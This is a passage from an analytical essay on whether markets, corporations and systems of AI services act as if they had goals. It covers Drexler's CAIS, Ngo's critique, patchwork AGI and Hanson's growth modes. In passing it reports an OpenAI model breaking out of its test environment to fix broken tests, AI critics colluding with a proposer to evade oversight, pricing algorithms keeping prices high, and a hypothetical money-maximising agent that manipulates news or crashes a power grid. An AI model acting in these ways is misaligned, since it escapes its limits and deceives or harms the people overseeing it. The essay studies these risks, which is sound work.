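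In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent can avoid these losses and still have incomplete preferences. It can look ahead and reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its standards and better by at least one. An agent that can't look ahead won't notice the loss, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that Thornley's rule doesn't help an agent that can think about the future but doesn't know which trades it will be offered. His answer seems right for most real markets, where nobody knows exactly what will be offered next year.

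Real contracts have costs, however. Wentworth lists failed bargaining and different beliefs about the future as possible obstacles, and ordinary markets probably miss many deals as a result. AI systems may be able to negotiate at much lower cost, so an economy of AI traders could come closer than any human market to having a single set of goals. Those goals could also be harder to change. A market's as-if goal shifts whenever wealth changes hands, but a long-term contract could bind its parties to its original terms.

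### When the traders are AI systems

Governments can change what a market maximises by changing who owns what. According to the *second welfare theorem*, under suitable conditions a government can achieve any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving people to trade. If people prefer the equal outcome in the two-trader market, the government can move ownership from 90/10 to 50/50 without deciding how much x each person should consume. The main condition is convexity, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that production has no economies of scale.

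Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what other conditions the theorem requires when some participants are very capable AI systems. His version has seven necessary conditions, including a form of convexity. Institutions must have settled which participants' welfare counts, and must protect any rights that money can't replace. If an AI system chooses differently in different contexts, institutions need a stable way to decide which of its preferences to use. Nobody may manipulate other people's preferences between the redistribution and the trading. Institutions must also have rules for AI systems that modify or copy themselves, wherever this affects the outcome, and must be able to verify that the outcome is the one they intended.

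Perrier proves that the standard method of supporting an outcome with prices needs these conditions, but not that every other method would fail. Some of the problems are familiar, since advertisers already try to change what people want. But the classical theorem takes the participants and their preferences as given, which is harder to justify for AI systems. Hadfield and Koh cite one study in which language models behaved as if maximising expected utility, and another that challenges the idea that their preferences are stable.

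Manipulation can change a market's as-if goal without changing who owns what. If A persuades B to spend 60% of his money on x instead of 20% in the two-trader market with equal wealth, the share of total spending that goes to x rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. That is nearly as much as when A owned 90% of everything. B has lost nothing by his new preferences. The first welfare theorem still applies, so the new equilibrium is efficient by people's current preferences.

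If an AI system, A, splits into a thousand copies that divide its wealth and keep its 80/20 spending habits, the share of market spending that goes to x stays the same, because a market weights participants by their wealth, not their number. A government that gave every participant equal weight would have to decide whether A now counts once or a thousand times.

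## Are corporations and markets already a kind of superintelligence?

A company can have goals, and a market can behave as if it had them. Some writers go further and say that both are already superintelligences. They argue that corporations and markets outperform any individual at many tasks, and that both pursue profit, which differs from human welfare. If these premises are true, people have lived for centuries alongside superintelligent systems with the wrong goals.

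The first premise is true of some tasks. Nobody could build an airliner alone, but Airbus delivers hundreds a year. A forum post, *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists*, makes a similar point about markets, which produce far more than the same people could without any organisation. But researchers who worry about superintelligence have in mind a system that beats people at nearly everything, not just at one kind of task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. Large groups don't meet that standard, because they don't reliably beat individuals at tasks that are hard to divide. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

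The second premise suits companies better than markets, which have no procedure for adopting an aim. The science fiction writer Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, argues that companies share an implicit goal of generating revenue, whether they sell beer or life insurance, because those that don't make money go bust or are taken over by bigger companies. This shows that surviving companies bring in enough money, but not that they maximise it. Executives also care about their salaries, reputations and a quiet life.

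The third premise is truer of companies whose profits depend on large externalities than of those that mostly sell people what they want. So the argument establishes only the weaker claim that some organisations are more capable than individuals at some tasks and have aims that partly conflict with everyone else's.

### Two opposite morals

The forum post argues that people fear AI because it may be superintelligent, improve itself exponentially, resist alignment and work in ways that nobody understands. It claims that markets have all four properties. Global output grows exponentially, even defenders of free markets admit that markets fail, and no single person knows how to make a pencil from scratch. The post concludes that these properties can't be enough to make something an existential risk, since humanity has survived markets.

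This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the four words are enough to settle the question, but each word covers a wide range. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, which leaves time to notice a problem, argue about it and pass a law. An AI system that doubled its capabilities every few months would also be improving exponentially, but it would leave far less time to respond. The fact that people have survived economic growth is therefore only weak evidence that they would survive such a system.

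Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, draws the opposite moral in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. He used to find it odd that such a machine could outwit humanity but never ask whether its plan was a good idea, until he realised that corporations already behave this way. The people who run them are presumably capable of that kind of reflection, which he calls insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He thinks technologists imagine superintelligence as "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what they know, and he worries far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a machine becoming self-aware. In a later interview, quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New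 Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that most fears about technology are fears of how capitalism will use it.

Stross gave his talk in Leipzig the same month and called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain let anyone register a company for a fee. Boing Boing (2017) summed up his view as a claim that business leaders project onto computers their fear of the companies they nominally run. His best example is the group of industries built around cars. Carmakers need fuel, roads and insurance, and they lobby for laws that favour cars over trams. He calls this group an ecosystem, and it kills about 1.25 million people a year although no company in it aims to kill anyone.

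Economists and AI writers quickly attacked Chiang's essay. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) called it "an incoherent mess". Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) was just as harsh, but it accepted the similarity he described and added that evolution optimises for reproduction and politics for electability in the same relentless way.

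Chiang may be right about why billionaires fear AI, but people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. His comparison of AI to corporations also counts against his conclusion. If corporations do harm because they pursue a target without insight, a faster and more capable system with the same defect should worry him more than corporations do.

### Prices, forms and language models

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, says that machines, bureaucracies, and markets all reduce reality to narrow inputs and then look for patterns in them. A market takes in prices, a bureaucracy takes in boxes ticked on forms, and an image classifier takes in pixels. This makes them fast and lets them handle more data than any person could, but they miss whatever the inputs leave out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, investors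 relied on AAA ratings that misdescribed the bonds.

Markets, bureaucracies and AI systems get their data in different ways. In Danzig's words, "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge". A trader reveals what she knows because she can profit from it, a taxpayer fills in a form because the law requires it, and AI developers have mostly collected what other people had already produced. Danzig infers that even a superintelligence would be powerless without information, so controlling data is one way to control AI.

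He finds some reassurance in history. People once found markets and bureaucracies unnatural and dehumanising, and mostly got used to them. He also has a practical proposal, which is to supervise AI systems as an office supervises its junior staff. A new official passes exams, but she then goes through probation and audits, and gets more authority only as her record justifies it. Danzig thinks a single round of testing before release is no more adequate for a machine that keeps changing. But societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, and he expects AI to leave much less time. (Some of the essay has dated. Danzig wrote that insight into causes remained exclusively human, which is hard to square with language models that can trace a fault through a long program and fix it.)

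The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi use the comparison to argue that AI models aren't agents at all. Their *Behold the AI shoggoth* takes up an internet joke that depicts language models as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft. They respond that markets and bureaucracies are much older monsters of the same family. Shalizi's blog post *On Shoggothim* (2023) describes language models as "recent and still-minor members" of this family, which simplifies and repurposes the products of human minds.

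Farrell and colleagues (2025), including the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, compare a language model to a price in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Just as a price condenses what many traders know, a model condenses a vast amount of writing into something people can query. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. An intelligent agent, by contrast, perceives a changing world, revises its picture of it and comes up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues think people mistake models for agents, and talk about what "the market" wants, because stories about characters are easier to follow than statistics.

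On this view the second premise fails, because neither markets nor AI models pursue anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay by Farrell and Shalizi, says that markets, bureaucracies and existing AI all lack "anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality". That seems right about markets but less convincing about companies. It also fits a language model better than the systems developers build from one. A program that runs a model repeatedly, gives it tools, checks the results and revises its plan does several of the things that Farrell and colleagues list as marks of an agent. They accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, but in early 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from human abilities.

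### Limits that come from having human members

Corporations differ from the AI systems people fear in at least four ways, all of which depend on corporations being made up of people.

A large company can do a lot of work, but it responds slowly to any one event. If a decision needs five people in turn and each takes a day, it takes five days, however many other people the company employs. Five AI systems that each took a minute would finish in five minutes. Companies are controllable partly because they are slow, so governments, which are also slow, can still sometimes catch up. Replacing the staff with AI systems would mostly remove this limit on speed, although factories would still take time to build and crops to grow. In some markets the limit has already largely disappeared. Danzig cites an estimate that machines initiate about three-quarters of American stock trading.

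No company can duplicate its best engineer. A restaurant chain can copy its manual to a new branch, but it still has to hire and train kitchen staff, some of whom will be bad at the job. A company staffed by AI could run a second copy of its best system as soon as it had the hardware. The copy would have the same flaws, so the company might grow very quickly and then fail in the same way everywhere at once.

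**Quality of ideas.** Suppose people's ideas for solving a problem score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a company asks each person for one idea and keeps the best. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best idea will score on average about 65 with ten people, 75 with a hundred, 82 with a thousand and 99 with a million. Going from a thousand people to a million adds only 17 points, and the best idea is still one that a single person thought of.

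This arithmetic underestimates companies in one way, because people build on each other's ideas. A modern airliner contains a century of improvements that no crowd could have produced in one round of suggestions. But the arithmetic also overestimates companies, because it assumes that they can tell which idea is best. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and a committee of those experts would have rejected it. Markets are less limited than companies in this respect, since an inventor needs only one investor to believe in her and can then let customers decide, but failed trials are expensive and some can't be repeated.

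AI members could remove this limit if they had better ideas than any person and could also judge those ideas. If human directors still had to understand and approve each plan, the limit would remain at that step. This requirement would make the company safer but probably less competitive, so its owners would have a reason to drop it.

A corporation's employees can refuse an order, tell a journalist or quit. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, some of them resigned, and Google decided not to renew it. Another company may take on the work that employees refuse, and most people who dislike what their employer does say nothing. But a secret is hard to keep when many people know it. If a thousand people know about a crime and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about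 1 in 23,000. If a thousand copies of one AI system know about it and all make the same decision, with a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is 99%.

Employees don't act independently of one another, since fear spreads through an office. A developer could also train an AI system to refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy. Of the four limits, losing this one would matter most to people outside the company, because governments and firms have always needed people to carry out their orders.

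The reassuring conclusion therefore relies on evidence from systems that have all four limits. Stross remarked that companies keep each employee only while she does her job more efficiently than software would. If he is right, a company could gradually lose these limits as software replaces its employees, without anyone deciding that it should.

### Leaded petrol

Even with human members, corporations can do enormous harm before anyone stops them. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. General Motors' researchers knew that alcohol also stopped knocking, but anyone could make alcohol, whereas the company could patent the use of lead.

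Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company to sell the additive under the name "Ethyl", which didn't mention lead. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died, and dozens more fell ill. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while the US Surgeon General held a conference. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government recognized the danger. But a committee of experts studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, and an industry-funded laboratory did most of it for the next four decades.

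Ethyl's owners made money, refiners got a cheap way to improve their fuel, and drivers got more power from each gallon. The lead mainly harmed children, whose developing brains are especially sensitive to it, and the price of leaded gasoline did not reflect any of that harm.

The industry began to lose control of the evidence in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then pushed carmakers towards catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it now had a reason to support its removal. The Environmental Protection Agency made large filling stations offer unleaded petrol from 1974 and set limits on lead to protect public health. Ethyl sued and lost. The agency cut the permitted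 amount by about 90% in the mid-1980s, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters, partly because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans.

Sales continued abroad. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges involving bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia to win business. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale in Ohio.

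The harm was unintended in the sense that nobody involved wanted to damage children's brains. But Henderson and others had predicted it, and the companies had a goal that gave them reasons to keep selling. When one country restricted the additive, the sellers looked for customers elsewhere, so regulation at home solved only part of the problem. A traffic jam or a drifting price can't respond to a restriction by seeking another way to continue.

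People eventually corrected the mistake, which gives the reassuring moral some support, but nearly fifty years passed between Henderson's warning and the first serious American limits. Correction was still possible because the poisoning was gradual, most of its victims survived, and removing the lead quickly reduced exposure. It also depended on people and institutions that Ethyl didn't control, and on a car industry whose interests had changed. Farrell and colleagues similarly point out that deposit insurance and libel law exist because people campaigned for them over many years.

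Patterson's measurements mattered partly because he worked for a university and didn't depend on the industry's laboratory. If the same AI developer supplied the toxicologists at a fuel company, a university and a regulator, a shared error could hide the harm from all three.

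## Could superintelligence arrive as many services with no overall goal?

Drexler asks what would happen if companies and markets consisted of AI systems, each built to do a limited job, instead of mostly people. He calls a full range of such systems *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. He thinks they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, without having an overall goal. His critics mostly accept that AI services would come first, but they doubt that people would stop there, because a system that pursues a goal by itself may be cheaper, faster or more profitable.

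### From one translator to general intelligence

An AI service delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the text in another language. A translator gets better as it learns more history, chemistry and psychology, so the best one might know more than any person. But it uses this knowledge to translate the text it is given, and what happens to the text afterwards is not part of its task.

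Drexler thinks that optimising an AI system harder can make it less dangerous, though people often assume the opposite. If developers reward a translation system for low running costs as well as quality, any computing it uses for something else reduces its reward. A racing car can't carry a load of passengers, because its designers left out everything that would slow it down. He expects strong optimisation for one task to remove other abilities in the same way.

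The next step is to automate AI research. As AI gradually takes over human tasks, it will also take over those that make up AI research, such as interpreting what customers ask for, suggesting designs, building and testing systems, and collecting feedback on systems already in use. One service might find a better training method, which makes it cheaper to build a testing service, which then finds faults in the next design. AI would improve AI faster and faster without any system rewriting itself, whereas in older accounts of superintelligence a single agent improves its own mind.

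Separating the builders from their products also lets a product improve without learning anything itself. Suppose a million self-driving cars each cover 30 miles a day and send their records to one development centre. The centre gets data from 30 million miles of driving a day, which one car would need about 2,700 years to collect. The centre can then test an update before any car receives it.

The system is general because some services develop other services. If somebody wants a service that doesn't exist yet, say one that reads medieval tax rolls, a development service builds it, so no single service has to be able to do everything. Drexler says the C in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means one AI system that can do nearly any intellectual task. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do something beyond CAIS has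 either misunderstood the model or thinks it wouldn't work.

This makes part of Drexler's claim true by definition, but it doesn't settle whether separate services would do a job as cheaply and as well as a single system. In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) doubts that they would. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.

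Ngo accepts that a very capable AI system might have separate parts, but he thinks training will find better parts than people can specify. He also argues that if any part that does useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and a system of services could be dangerous in all the usual ways. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

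Drexler's best counterexample is medical research, in which many different people develop techniques, run experiments, allocate money, review proposals and treat patients. Writers on AI risk had imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer and kidnapped people for its experiments. Drexler finds it difficult to imagine developers treating all the work of medical research as a single task for one system to learn. Both men may be right about different kinds of work, because institutions can divide up a field of research, but each new idea still has to be put together in one place.

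### Rational parts without a rational whole

In informal discussions, many people assumed that a system of superintelligent agents would behave like one superintelligent agent. The assumption draws on a coherence theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem applies to a single agent and does not show that a group of rational services would act the same way.

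Drexler replies that the conditions are very easy to meet. A system meets them if it never does anything, or if it values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once also meets them, because it takes more than one choice to be inconsistent. A translator that applies the same fixed function to every text can't violate them, however much it knows. So the fact that a system meets the conditions doesn't show how ambitious its goals are.

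This reply is weaker for a service that runs a warehouse for a year. Such a service makes thousands of connected decisions, and inconsistent ones would cost its owner money, so its developer has a reason to make it pursue one objective throughout.

Drexler also points out that rational agents can interact without maximising anything as a group. Suppose two forecasting services each decide whether to advertise. Each earns 3 if neither advertises and 2 if both do, because the adverts cost money and cancel each other out. If only one advertises, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Whatever the other does, each service earns more by advertising, so both advertise and earn 2. A single agent that wanted more money for both services would never choose this outcome, because both could earn 3 by not advertising.

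The example also shows a limit of the argument, because a system can fail to maximise anything its members want and still move in a predictable direction. An observer who assumed that the pair was trying to advertise as much as possible would predict its behaviour correctly. The pair therefore has a simple as-if goal, even though both members would be better off if the pair advertised less.

Drexler's more basic objection is that customers can do things with a group of services that they can't do with a single agent. For example, a customer who doubts one service's plan can ask a competing service to find flaws in it. Modeling the services as one agent excludes this option by assumption.

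It would also disappear in practice if the services made a deal with each other. Soares and Wentworth both came to expect capable traders to make agreements that turn a group into something like one agent. Drexler answers that fixed functions can't negotiate. That is true of the translator, but some services will exist to negotiate.

### Tropisms and will

Drexler uses the word *tropism* for a direction in which a whole system moves because of what happens locally in its parts. The term comes from biology, where it describes growth such as a shoot bending towards the light because the cells on its darker side grow longer. Drexler expects a system of services to move, as the world economy already does, towards the five standard examples of instrumental convergence: surviving, keeping its goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

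Each of these movements has ordinary causes. Owners scrap software that is useless or disrupts their other systems, so the software that survives tends to be useful and stable. Security services protect other programs from tampering. Competition between suppliers leads to better chips and algorithms. A service that people will pay for can afford more machines, and Drexler notes that a service that steals can too. The whole system can grow even if no part of it has growth as a goal.

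Drexler allows that it might be useful to think of an economy as having a will, but he denies that a tropism is the same as a will. He also thinks it is circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to get more resources, because only an agent acts to achieve an end.

This is a good argument that the whole system has no represented goal, but the system could still have a goal in the weaker senses. Suppose a government closes a third of the data centres that AI services use. The price of computing rises, new data centres become more profitable, and investors build them in other countries. This feedback restores growth, so growth is a self-correcting tendency, and a government that wanted to limit it would have to keep intervening.

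A tropism can also lead to dangerous agents without the circular step. If agents earn more than bounded services, people will build agents, and this requires no decision by the system as a whole.

### Collusion and control

Drexler hopes to use superintelligent services to check one another. One service could propose a plan while several others looked for flaws in it. The usual objection is that the critics would secretly cooperate with the proposer. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. It works best among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when it can succeed even if some refuse to join.

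Designers can create the opposite conditions by using many different systems, giving the critics conflicting objectives, retaining no memory between questions, and giving each system only the information it needs. A single honest critic might then be enough to expose a deception.

How well the critics catch deception depends largely on how different they are. If each of ten critics misses 30% of deceptions, independently of the others, only about six deceptions in a million get past all ten. But suppose the ten are versions of the same model, and 5% of deceptions exploit a blind spot they all share. Then about 5% will get past all ten, and adding more critics of the same kind will hardly help.

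Drexler's remedies also suit some services better than others. A panel that answers questions can work without memory, but a trading system usually can't. Traders in an online market meet the same competitors every day and can see one another's prices, which is close to the conditions in which Drexler says collusion works best. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without being instructed to.

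Another worry is that competition will force people to hand over control to AI. Drexler agrees that it will in what he calls tactical matters, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where speed is critical. He thinks it won't in strategy, where quality matters more than speed and there is usually time to think. People can also approve a fast response in advance, as in American nuclear strategy, which took decades to develop but allows for an immediate counter-attack. And an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a person in a hurry can pick one by instinct. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone removes them by force.

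Ngo asks why a company would keep a chief executive who couldn't improve on an AI's strategic advice. Drexler can answer that people's preferences are uncertain, so someone must choose between options with different costs and risks. This answer is more convincing for a president than for a chief executive. Voters have many reasons to want a person in charge, but shareholders mostly want profit, and an executive who always picks the AI's top recommendation costs them her salary and slows decisions without improving them. Drexler notes that leaders may lose their positions if they lose the trust of more powerful people, and for an executive those people include the shareholders.

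A system that writes the list of options has some influence over the choice. Drexler thinks developers can train an adviser to predict the consequences of each option without training it to get its advice accepted. But he concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

### Why people turn tools into agents

In 2016, three years before Drexler's report, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people would turn AI tools into agents. A tool that only gives advice is slower to use, because a person has to act on the advice. Agents may also become more capable than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to work on each part of a problem. A medical system that can order a blood test should make better diagnoses than one that has only the results a doctor sends.

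One reply is that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from prediction. Language models first learned most of what they know by predicting text people had already written, which didn't require acting in the world. An agent might then be only a small addition to a very capable tool. But a small addition is easy to make, so this reply gives little reason to expect people to leave the tool as it is.

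Training has also moved in the direction Gwern expected. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, in which models often practise on artificial tasks, have started to use as much computing as the initial learning from general data, or more.

A tool might even recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, starts from the idea that a good plan makes the best use of the user's resources, including the AI system itself, which may be the most powerful of them. If a hospital asks a planning service how to shorten its waiting lists, the best plan might be to let the service run the appointments. The service could recommend this without valuing power, simply because the plan would work.

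*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It also claims that training on harder problems makes systems more agent-like whether or not engineers intend it. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was still working on its assigned task, so the example is weak evidence that it had an aim of its own. But it shows that a model can go outside its intended limits to complete a bounded task.

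The most tempting agent to build may be one that makes money. A bounded service earns money only when its owner finds it a job, while an agent told to earn as much as possible can also find the jobs itself and reinvest its earnings. The open-ended goal that makes such an agent profitable for its owner also makes it dangerous, because instrumental convergence gives it reasons to seek power.

Drexler recognises this danger. He imagines an AI system with internet access, trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He writes that such agents present "particularly difficult problems".

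Ngo thinks a company could end up with a similar system by gradually removing people from its decisions. The company's separate services would merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and the company's owners might tell that system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Even if every other service were bounded, the one that coordinates them might not be. Something has to choose the right services for each new task, combine them and monitor the results, perhaps for years. Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and that if it had a goal of its own, it could use the bounded services to pursue that goal. He guesses that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services as well. In that case, their disagreement is again about how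 well people can split up a complicated job.

Drexler accepts that linked services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and that no sharp line separates agents from other systems. He calls for research on how to design reliable systems of services and on what emergent agents would be like.

He also expects that people will have very capable AI services before anyone can build a superintelligent agent, and could use them for advice and defence. Ngo agrees that services are less likely to cause a catastrophe, but thinks unified agents would eventually overtake them by improving themselves more efficiently. He therefore favours research on agents, though he is less sure about this than about his other claims. To illustrate his reasoning, he notes that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points of risk, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5.

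### One model in many jobs

Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Ngo suspected that this would be inefficient, because people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services needed the same abilities, it would make sense to put those abilities into one system. Large language models have mostly proved Ngo right. The same model can translate a letter, summarise a contract and write a program, so a developer doesn't have to build a new one for each task.

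A made-up example shows how much this changes the economics. Suppose training a system from scratch costs $1 billion for each of 200 tasks. Automating them all would cost $200 billion, and companies would probably start with the most profitable tasks and automate the rest over many years. Now suppose a general model costs $20 billion to train and another $10 million to adapt to each task. Automating all 200 tasks would then cost $22 billion. Nothing happens until somebody has spent the first $20 billion, but after that most of the tasks are cheap to automate, so automation could happen quickly.

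Few companies can spend $20 billion before earning anything, which affects whether one developer could pull ahead of the rest. It also means that thousands of apparently separate services may be adapted from a few models and share the same blind spots. The case of ten critics who all miss the same deception is therefore more realistic now than it was in 2019.

By 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. He thought they might make general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build some. But he argued that generality also makes specialisation easier, since a developer can fit a general model to a narrow role with instructions or a little extra training. A model that fixes one fault in a program and then stops provides a bounded service, even if it could do many other tasks.

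This defence preserves the model but weakens its argument for safety. In the original version, a translator was safe partly because it could do little else. In the revised version, it has many other abilities, and its safety depends on what people ask it to do, what tools they give it and whether it stays within its role.

Drexler was right that a great many AI systems would be at work at once. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. But these populations have little of the division of labour he expected. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among present-day AI agents is often superficial, because it may amount to giving one general model different instructions. They say that groups of agents often gain efficiency by working in parallel, and that it is unclear whether this will change.

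Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. He thought CAIS might be a good model of the early steps towards AGI and a worse one of the later period that worried him most. The evidence to 2026 fits his view of the early steps less neatly than he expected, because the services came from general models from the start. It is too early to tell whether he was right about the later period.

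### Patchworks and markets

In 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested that general intelligence might first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They called this "patchwork AGI". Suppose one agent can only read scanned accounts and another can only do statistics. A third can do neither, but it can divide a job into parts and hire the other two. Together they can analyse a company's finances. With enough agents and enough different skills, the group might be able to do most intellectual work, even if no developer had built an AGI.

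The hypothesis depends on agents having complementary skills, so it becomes less likely if single models can do everything themselves. But two agents that run on the same model can still have access to different resources. One may have a hospital's records and the other a laboratory's robots, so they need each other to run a clinical trial.

Genewein and colleagues consider whether superintelligence could arise in a similar way, for example from a market in AI services and tools, an idea for which they cite Drexler. Prices and auctions would direct each task to an agent that could do it well, and the market might solve problems in ways that no participant understood. They take this possibility seriously, but they describe emergence in such systems as poorly understood and are not making a forecast based on a known mechanism.

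A central system could also coordinate a large number of AGI agents, which might all be copies of one another. Human organisations need layers of management partly because a chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. This weakens Hayek's case against central planning, which relied on the difficulty of getting local knowledge to the centre. It doesn't remove the difficulty, since local owners might still have reasons to withhold what they know.

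Genewein and colleagues don't think either arrangement has to prevail everywhere. Only the central coordinator would readily give the whole system a represented goal. But they suggest that fully automated corporations might become group agents, with motives distinct from those of their members. A market might contain many such corporations, which could have goals even if the market as a whole had none.

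Falling costs make large populations of agents more likely in either case. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Owners could use the savings to run more agents or larger models.

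Tests of individual agents could miss what a patchwork of them can do. In the accounting example, testing each agent would correctly show that none of them can analyse a company's finances alone. Tests could miss a more dangerous ability in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade inside controlled "sandbox" economies, with audits, reputation systems and human oversight. A sandbox could be sealed or let some transactions through. But agents in a sealed sandbox can't earn money from customers outside it, so owners who want those profits will have a reason to ask for openings.

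## Will advanced AI stay spread across an economy or concentrate in one system?

An economy of AI services could start with thousands of owners and end up with one or a few. A single developer might improve its systems so much faster than everyone else that it takes over most of the world's work, or companies run by AI might keep merging until hardly any are left. This matters because a company, unlike a market, has a way to adopt a goal and act on it. Hanson thinks a sudden takeover by one developer is very unlikely, based mainly on the history of economic growth.

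That history is his *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to judge a new one. AI that could do most human jobs would change the economy more than almost any earlier invention, so he compares it with the two largest changes on record, the arrival of farming and of industry.

### Growth in three steps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are based on population, since people lived close to subsistence and extra output mostly went to feeding more people. In the model, the economy grows in "modes", each with a steady doubling time. A new mode begins as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy. Most such sectors slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, but very occasionally one changes the economy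 so much that the other sectors speed up to match it.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Doublings during the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 so far | about 140 times |

Hanson used the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a) to combine an old mode that produces x with a new one that produces y. If a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. If a is large, the total is close to the larger output, so the new mode adds little to the total until it catches up, and then it takes over abruptly. The best fit for farming was a = 2.4. At that value, an old sector that produces 100 and a new one that produces 10 make 100.2 together instead of 110, which is plausible for hunters and farmers who competed for the same land. For industry, a was only 0.094, meaning that the old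 and new modes helped each other and the changeover was gradual.

If another growth mode arrives and is faster than industry by a similar factor, Hanson calculates that output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He later made the argument with rounder numbers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he assumed that output now doubles every 15 years and that the earlier transitions sped growth up by factors of 60 and 250. Dividing 15 years, or about 780 weeks, by those factors gives doubling times of 13 weeks and about 3 weeks. The article's range is shorter, "from a week to a month". That range fits better if he started from the 6.3 years in his earlier model, which gives 5.5 weeks and 1.3 weeks when divided by the same factors.

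The answer depends on choices like this. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. A version of the model that adds the modes together gives a range from 18 days to four years. The start date of the next mode is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, while other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

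### Fast growth with many winners

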